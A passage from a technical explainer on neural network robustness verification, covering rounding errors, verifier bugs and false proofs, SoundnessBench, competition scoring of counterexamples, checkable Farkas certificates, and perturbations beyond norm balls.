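The networks were trained for Lipschitz certification, which favours Murray's method, but GPUPoly had to certify only a smaller ball, so the two methods' exact columns are hard to compare. The loss from rounding is still clear for each method. GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding error at every product in its analysis, and these allowances accumulate through the layers. Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop.

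Neither method loses any certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, so running the network at higher precision is a simple remedy if the slowdown is acceptable. At 16 bits, which many deployed networks use to save time and memory, neither method certifies anything. Murray's theory also assumes standard rounding and excludes activations such as the sigmoid, whose computation adds further rounding errors.

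Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic. Most of the proofs counted in the competitions therefore apply to an idealised network without rounding errors. For an ordinary 32-bit network and an input with some margin, the result probably also holds when the network runs with rounding, but the proof does not establish that.

### Bugs in verifiers

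A verifier can also be wrong about the idealised network because its code has a bug. Such errors are hard to notice because, if one tool proves robustness and no other tool finds an adversarial example, the proof may be either an advance or a mistake. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark. The organisers later traced these proofs to a fault involving an external solver.

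Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of test problems whose answers are known because they planted the adversarial examples themselves. They generated random inputs with random labels and chose a point near the edge of the ball around each input. They trained a network to mislabel that point by a narrow margin while resisting PGD everywhere else in the ball. They kept only the planted points that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps could find, which left 206 hidden adversarial examples in 26 small networks. On the two networks where they measured this distance, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network labels correctly, which explains why attacks miss them.

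Any proof of robustness on these problems is false. Marabou's 2023 version produced 29 false proofs, on transformers and on a network with tanh activations. When they split on neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each produced ten on networks with average pooling. PyRAT and Marabou's 2024 version produced none, and no tool produced any on the ordinary ReLU networks.

The ten false proofs from α,β-CROWN and the ten from NeuralSAT came from the same bug. Both tools compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which assumed that pooling windows never overlap and gave wrong bounds when they did. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The developers have fixed this bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to the commercial solver Gurobi.

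Verification problems with known answers can also be made from 3-SAT formulas whose answers are known, using the translation to ReLU networks that proves verification is NP-hard. Manino and colleagues include 96 such networks, half safe and half unsafe, and the verification competition has a similar benchmark.

A verifier can also check its own bounds as it runs. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, the tool that reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems in 2026, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every neuron stays within its computed bounds. If a tool computed an upper bound of 0.1 for h2 in the example at ε = 1.4, running the network at x = 1.4 would give h2 = 0.4 and expose the error. Passing this check does not prove that the verifier has no bugs.

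### When a counterexample counts

In the competition, one wrong answer cancels the points from fifteen correct ones, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one that claims an adversarial example must produce it, and if it does, the other tool receives the penalty. A false proof is therefore penalised only if some tool finds an adversarial example.

Rounding complicates the check. Earlier competitions accepted adversarial examples that violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose ε is 1.4999999 in the example and the tolerance is one millionth. One tool could then correctly prove robustness while another submitted x = 1.5, which is outside the ball but within the tolerance.

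In 2026 Ladner and colleagues required the submitted input to lie exactly within the ball. They ran the network on it with a fixed version of standard software, and sorted the results as follows:

| Result of the reference run | Points | Can it refute another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, with no tolerance | 10 | Yes |
| Wrong label only if scores may be off by up to 0.0001 | 10 | No |
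| Correct label by more than that | −150 | No |

Two contradictory answers can both earn points. At ε = 1.49999 the smallest margin is 0.00008, so x = 1.49999 counts as an adversarial example within the tolerance, although the network is robust. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It stops a counterexample that passes only within the tolerance from discrediting a valid proof, and it doesn't penalise a tool for a rounding difference it cannot control. The reference run also rounds, so even a counterexample that passes without the tolerance shows only how the network behaves in that environment.

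Scoring details can affect the ranking. Under an alternative scheme that Kaulen and colleagues considered for the 2025 competition, NNV and nnenum would have swapped fifth and sixth place.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it. Checking a proof of robustness without trusting the verifier requires a certificate for every case in the verifier's search.

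For a linear program, the certificate is a list of multipliers. Write the constraints as A·v ≤ b, where v contains all the variables. Suppose there are non-negative multipliers λ with

λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

If some v satisfied the constraints, multiplying them by λ and adding them up would give 0 ≤ λᵀb < 0, which is impossible. So the constraints have no solution. Conversely, by Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever linear inequalities have no solution.

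Take the example at ε = 1.4, split on h2. If h2 is on, it equals x − 1, and an adversarial example would have to satisfy

2·h1 − 10x ≤ −11 (the margin is at most zero)

x − h1 ≤ −0.5 (h1 is at least x + 0.5)

x ≤ 1.4 (the input is in the ball).

With multipliers 1, 2 and 8, the left-hand sides cancel and the sum is 0 ≤ −0.8. If h2 is off, the constraints include 2·h1 ≤ −1 and −h1 ≤ 0, and multipliers 1 and 2 give 0 ≤ −1. The five multipliers and the split on h2 are a complete proof that the network is robust.

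Gokavarapu's theoretical paper also gives rules for checking a whole tree of cases. The checker confirms that the two branches of every split cover all possibilities and that each final case has valid multipliers. If a case uses bounds on a neuron, as the triangle relaxation does, those bounds need their own certificates. A bound proved in both branches also holds before the split. For example, the margin is at least 1 with h2 off and at least 0.8 with h2 on, so it is at least 0.8 overall. A short program can do all of this by adding and multiplying exact fractions.

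Solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so their multipliers may leave a small remainder, such as 0.000000001·x, where the terms should cancel. Since x is at most 1.4 in size, a checker can verify that the remainder is far too small to close a gap of 0.8. Only cases with a very small gap need more accurate multipliers.

Checking the certificate would have exposed the backdoor in the MNIST network. In exact arithmetic ω − ω + 1 is 1, so the backdoor satisfies the constraints and no valid multipliers exist. Checking would not have exposed the failure in the network in which Murray added a million to each neuron, because its certificates are correct in exact arithmetic and the failure occurs only in the deployed network.

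Few verifiers produce such proofs. Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this doesn't help verifiers built independently. The certificates also get longer as the search grows, since a proof with a million cases needs a million lists of multipliers.

Lipschitz certification is simple enough that researchers have proved a certifier correct. That certifier computes Lipschitz constants in exact fractions, which is too slow for large networks. Murray replaced this step with 64-bit arithmetic that tracks its own error, and checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq. However, the experiments used a separate Python version that has no such proof.

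### Changes outside the ball

Even a perfectly checked proof covers only one ball around one input. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often a similar proof would succeed on new images of the same kind, but proves nothing about any particular one. A system could certify each input as it arrives, which is practical if the method takes milliseconds but usually not if it takes minutes.

The ball also excludes many changes that people would consider minor. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, a change of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dimming a photograph by 1% changes a white pixel by 2.55/255, which exceeds the radius of 2/255 used in most CIFAR-10 experiments. The ball does contain many noise patterns that no camera would produce. Critics can fairly say that researchers verify norm balls largely because the balls are easy to write down.

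Constraint encodings are not limited to norm balls, however. Dimming an image x* by up to 20% is

x′ = a·x*, with a between 0.8 and 1,

which is linear and has a single unknown in place of 784. Verifiers are good at such problems because they can split the range of a into small pieces. Rotation also has one unknown, the angle, but each pixel value depends on it in a nonlinear way, so the verifier has to enclose a curve. Camera motion works similarly, with the camera's position or angle as the unknown. It also requires knowing how far away the objects in the scene are, because near objects move more in the image than distant ones. The competition's metaroom benchmark covers perturbations of this kind.

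Some changes, such as a different handwriting style, have no simple formula. For these, researchers can use a generative model, a network G that turns a short list of numbers c into an image. The constraints become

‖c − c*‖ ≤ ε and x′ = G(c),

followed by the classifier's own constraints. If G uses ReLUs, the encoding is the same as before, only longer. The proof then covers every image that G produces from codes near c*, but no others, so its value depends on how well G represents real variation.

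Buzhinsky and colleagues measured robustness to changes in such codes on three image classification tasks. They searched for adversarial examples instead of proving that none exist. They found that this robustness was associated more with a classifier's ordinary accuracy than with its robustness to small pixel changes. This supports the objection to norm balls, because a network that is robust to one kind of change need not be robust to the other.

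Text can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can, so researchers use an embedding, a list of numbers that another network computes from a sentence. They collect several wordings of the same sentence, compute their embeddings and verify the main network on the smallest box that contains them. With two-number embeddings (0.1, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.2), the box runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first number and from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. It also contains (0.3, 0.4), which may belong to no sentence or to one with a different meaning. An adversarial example in the box may therefore be harmless, and a wording that nobody collected may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover errors in the network that computes the embedding.
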